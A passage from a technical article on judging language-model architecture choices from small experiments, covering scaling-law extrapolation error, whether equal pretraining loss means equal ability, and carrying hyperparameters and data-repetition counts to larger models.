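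This is the accepted answer, but Lourie and colleagues knew it before they began, and one of their fits contradicts it. The fit that gave each design its own irreducible loss predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested. Pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs had to share one irreducible loss. The two fits predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

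There is a case for assuming that all designs share the same irreducible loss, since part of it comes from the text itself, which no model can predict perfectly, and that part is the same for every design. Bornschein and colleagues made a similar assumption about image classifiers. But a design can also level off at a higher loss because it lacks some ability, and assuming a shared irreducible loss rules this out. A better test would apply the four diagnostics to an open question and register the prediction before the large runs.

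The other argument against post-norm is that a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. Zhao and colleagues provide some independent support. HybridNorm, one of their two successful changes at 1.2 billion parameters, normalises before attention and after the feedforward layer. At 3 billion parameters and with the same recipe, its training broke down with all three seeds. This also shows that a design can become harder to train as the network grows.

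### Why extrapolation amplifies errors

The fitted laws disagreed about post-norm at large sizes because small errors in the measurements grow as a curve extends beyond them. Suppose that the irreducible loss is known. The logarithm of the remaining loss, $y$, is then a straight line in the logarithm of the model's size, $u$, if text grows in proportion. When researchers fit this line by least squares to $K$ sizes, the prediction at a new size $u_\star$ is a weighted sum of the measurements:

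$$\hat{y}(u_\star) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j\, y_j, \qquad h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star - \bar{u})(u_j - \bar{u})}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar{u})^2}.$$

An error in measurement $j$ therefore changes the prediction by $h_j$ times that error. The table gives the weights for a fit to measurements at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The last column is the random error of the prediction as a multiple of the error in one measurement, assuming that the four measurements have independent errors of equal size.

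| Predicted size | 4 million | 8 million | 17 million | 34 million | Error multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 268 million | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 8.6 billion | −2.6 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Because the loss at the smallest size has a negative weight in the extrapolation, under-tuning a design only at that size makes it look better at large sizes. If the search at 4 million parameters misses the best settings, the measured loss there is too high, so the fitted line is too steep and the predicted loss of a large model is too low. This may be why post-norm, which was harder to tune at every size, appeared to win eventually.

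In practice the irreducible loss is also unknown, and the fit has to estimate it from curves that are still falling. Consider two made-up laws for the loss at relative size $x$:

$$L_1(x) = 1 + x^{-0.25}, \qquad L_2(x) = 0.5 + 1.5\,x^{-0.15}.$$

The two laws never differ by more than 0.7% between $x = 1$ and $x = 8$, so a modest amount of noise would make them indistinguishable there, but at $x = 1{,}000$ they predict 1.18 and 1.03. Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The fitted laws were similar near the data but diverged beyond it, and they gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues advise against choosing the design with the lowest extrapolated final loss, and trust comparisons of laws only near the sizes measured.

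### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

All of this uses pretraining loss to measure how good a design is. Lourie and colleagues defend that choice with the strong claim that two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size, settings or architecture. If so, a design that reaches a given loss with less compute would also reach every ability with less compute.

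The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the pretraining data moved the models onto a different curve. Changing the architecture from Llama, a Transformer, to Mamba, a linear model, moved them very little, and so did changing model size, context length or optimizer settings.

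*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Models with the same pretraining loss performed the same on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or amount of training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that models of different sizes fall on a single curve, even when they are trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text.

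These curves are too imprecise for comparing architectures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list a Llama and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters and a loss of 2.90 on its pretraining data. Their average losses on the test questions were 4.04 and 3.88 respectively, a difference of 4%. Pretraining Mamba on other data raised its test loss to 4.70 or 4.75, so architecture mattered much less than data. But a researcher choosing an architecture has already fixed the data, and a 4% difference is then large.

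Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained more than 200 versions of the Transformer for *Scale Efficiently*. They also found that pretraining loss predicts ability well over a wide range of model sizes, because a tiny model will hardly ever beat a huge one, but can fail to do so among models of similar size, which are the ones designers choose between. A wide network with 12 layers had a better pretraining loss than a narrower one with 32, but after fine-tuning it scored 76.5 on the SuperGLUE language tests, while the deeper network scored 79.9. The difference in scores can be larger between different kinds of architecture. In the 2022 comparison by Tay and colleagues, a convolutional model and a Transformer with the same pretraining loss scored 64.1 and 74.0 on SuperGLUE.

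The best reply to both results is that they measure ability after fine-tuning, which changes the model again and may suit some architectures better than others. Lourie and colleagues' claim is about pretrained models before fine-tuning.

That reply doesn't work against Zhao and colleagues, who tested their models without fine-tuning. They report three changes to the Transformer that did badly:

| Change | Increase in loss | Drop in benchmark average (points) |
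|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid attention | 2.4% | 16.1 |
| Scalable softmax (SSMax) | 3.0% | 6.2 |
| Attention over earlier layers (AttnRes) | 13% | 6.1 |

Sigmoid attention had a much lower loss than AttnRes but scored 10 points worse, so no single curve from loss to ability can fit both. In ordinary attention, a softmax makes the weights a token gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. Sigmoid attention sets each weight separately, which Zhao and colleagues suggest makes it harder for the model to look up one particular token. They had not tuned each design, but poor tuning can't explain why the two designs don't fit one curve, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models stay on the same curve when the optimizer settings change.

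Choosing by loss would still have led to the right decision here. All three changes raised the loss, so a researcher would have correctly rejected them all. An increase of 2.4% is also larger than the 2% that separated Qwen3.5 from OLMo3. But the researcher would have had a very wrong idea of how bad sigmoid attention was.

The linear models in Allen-Zhu's experiments are a harder case because the loss can favour the weaker design. At 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than the Transformer on Wikipedia text, 9.38 against 9.60. But unlike the Transformer, it couldn't reliably find a fact behind 2,000 tokens of unrelated text. MiniMax's windowed models also kept up on standard benchmarks but fell behind on long inputs.

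Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide such failures. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a fact far back in the text. If a design's loss is 0.5 higher on those tokens but 0.005 lower on all the others, its average loss is almost unchanged. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) similarly reports that models pretrained on different data could have equal validation loss but different scores on a task. It addresses this by weighting tokens according to how much they reveal about the ability in question.

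The third diagnostic that Lourie and colleagues recommend is to check that loss tracks ability. They checked this with multiple-choice tests on models trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, so they would not have found a weakness in retrieval from long texts. Adding a retrieval test would take little compute. Loss seems a reasonable measure for changes that don't affect how information moves between tokens, such as a different width, but for a new kind of attention, equal loss is weak evidence of equal ability.

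### Carrying settings to larger models

After tuning a small model, a researcher still needs settings for the large one. One approach writes each hyperparameter as a constant times a function of model size. If the function is right, the best constant is the same at every size, so a search on small models also finds it for the large one. The maximal update parametrization (μP) of 2021 is the best-known example. Another approach finds the best settings at several sizes and fits a scaling law to them.

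Lourie and colleagues report that many such methods work reasonably well, probably because imperfect settings do little harm to large models. They had less success predicting how the loss would change with the settings as models grew. A simple model that assumed the best settings stay the same was a strong baseline. Their best prediction model still had a typical error of about 0.08 bits per character at 268 million parameters, several times the gap between Qwen3.5 and OLMo3.

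Some settings matter more as the model grows. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how often to repeat scarce text. Each run made $r$ passes over 100 million tokens of specialised text, with general web text as the other 20% of the training tokens, for a total of $125r$ million tokens.

For Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes over the data gave a lower loss than 8 in a model with 50 million parameters. In larger models, 8 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.10 at 80 million parameters and by 0.52 at 520 million. Wang and Kanamori repeated the comparison at 520 million parameters with six new seeds and got a difference of 0.51. The loss was lower with 8 passes in all 12 pairs of runs, and 8 passes took half the training tokens. They explain the reversal by noting that more training lowers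 the loss, but repeating a fixed set of text eventually raises the loss on new text, and this second effect grows faster with model size.

This is consistent with the finding that large models are easier to tune, because Lourie and colleagues increased the text together with the model. Wang and Kanamori kept the specialised text fixed, as researchers do when they train ever larger networks on the same subset. Choosing the number of passes with a small network can then put a larger one at a disadvantage, and a comparison of two designs of different sizes may come down to which one tolerates repetition better. Whether larger models do better with more or less repetition depends on the training budget. Wang and Kanamori cite another study in which larger models did best with slightly more repetition when the number of training tokens grew with the model.

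They dealt with the problem by shortlisting three of the seven numbers of passes, using runs with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to predict how much worse each would be at a larger size. On medical and legal text, the shortlist included the best of the seven at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best value from 80 million parameters at 520 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text. Testing only the shortlist at 520 million parameters would have taken 66% less compute than testing all seven, even after counting the small runs.
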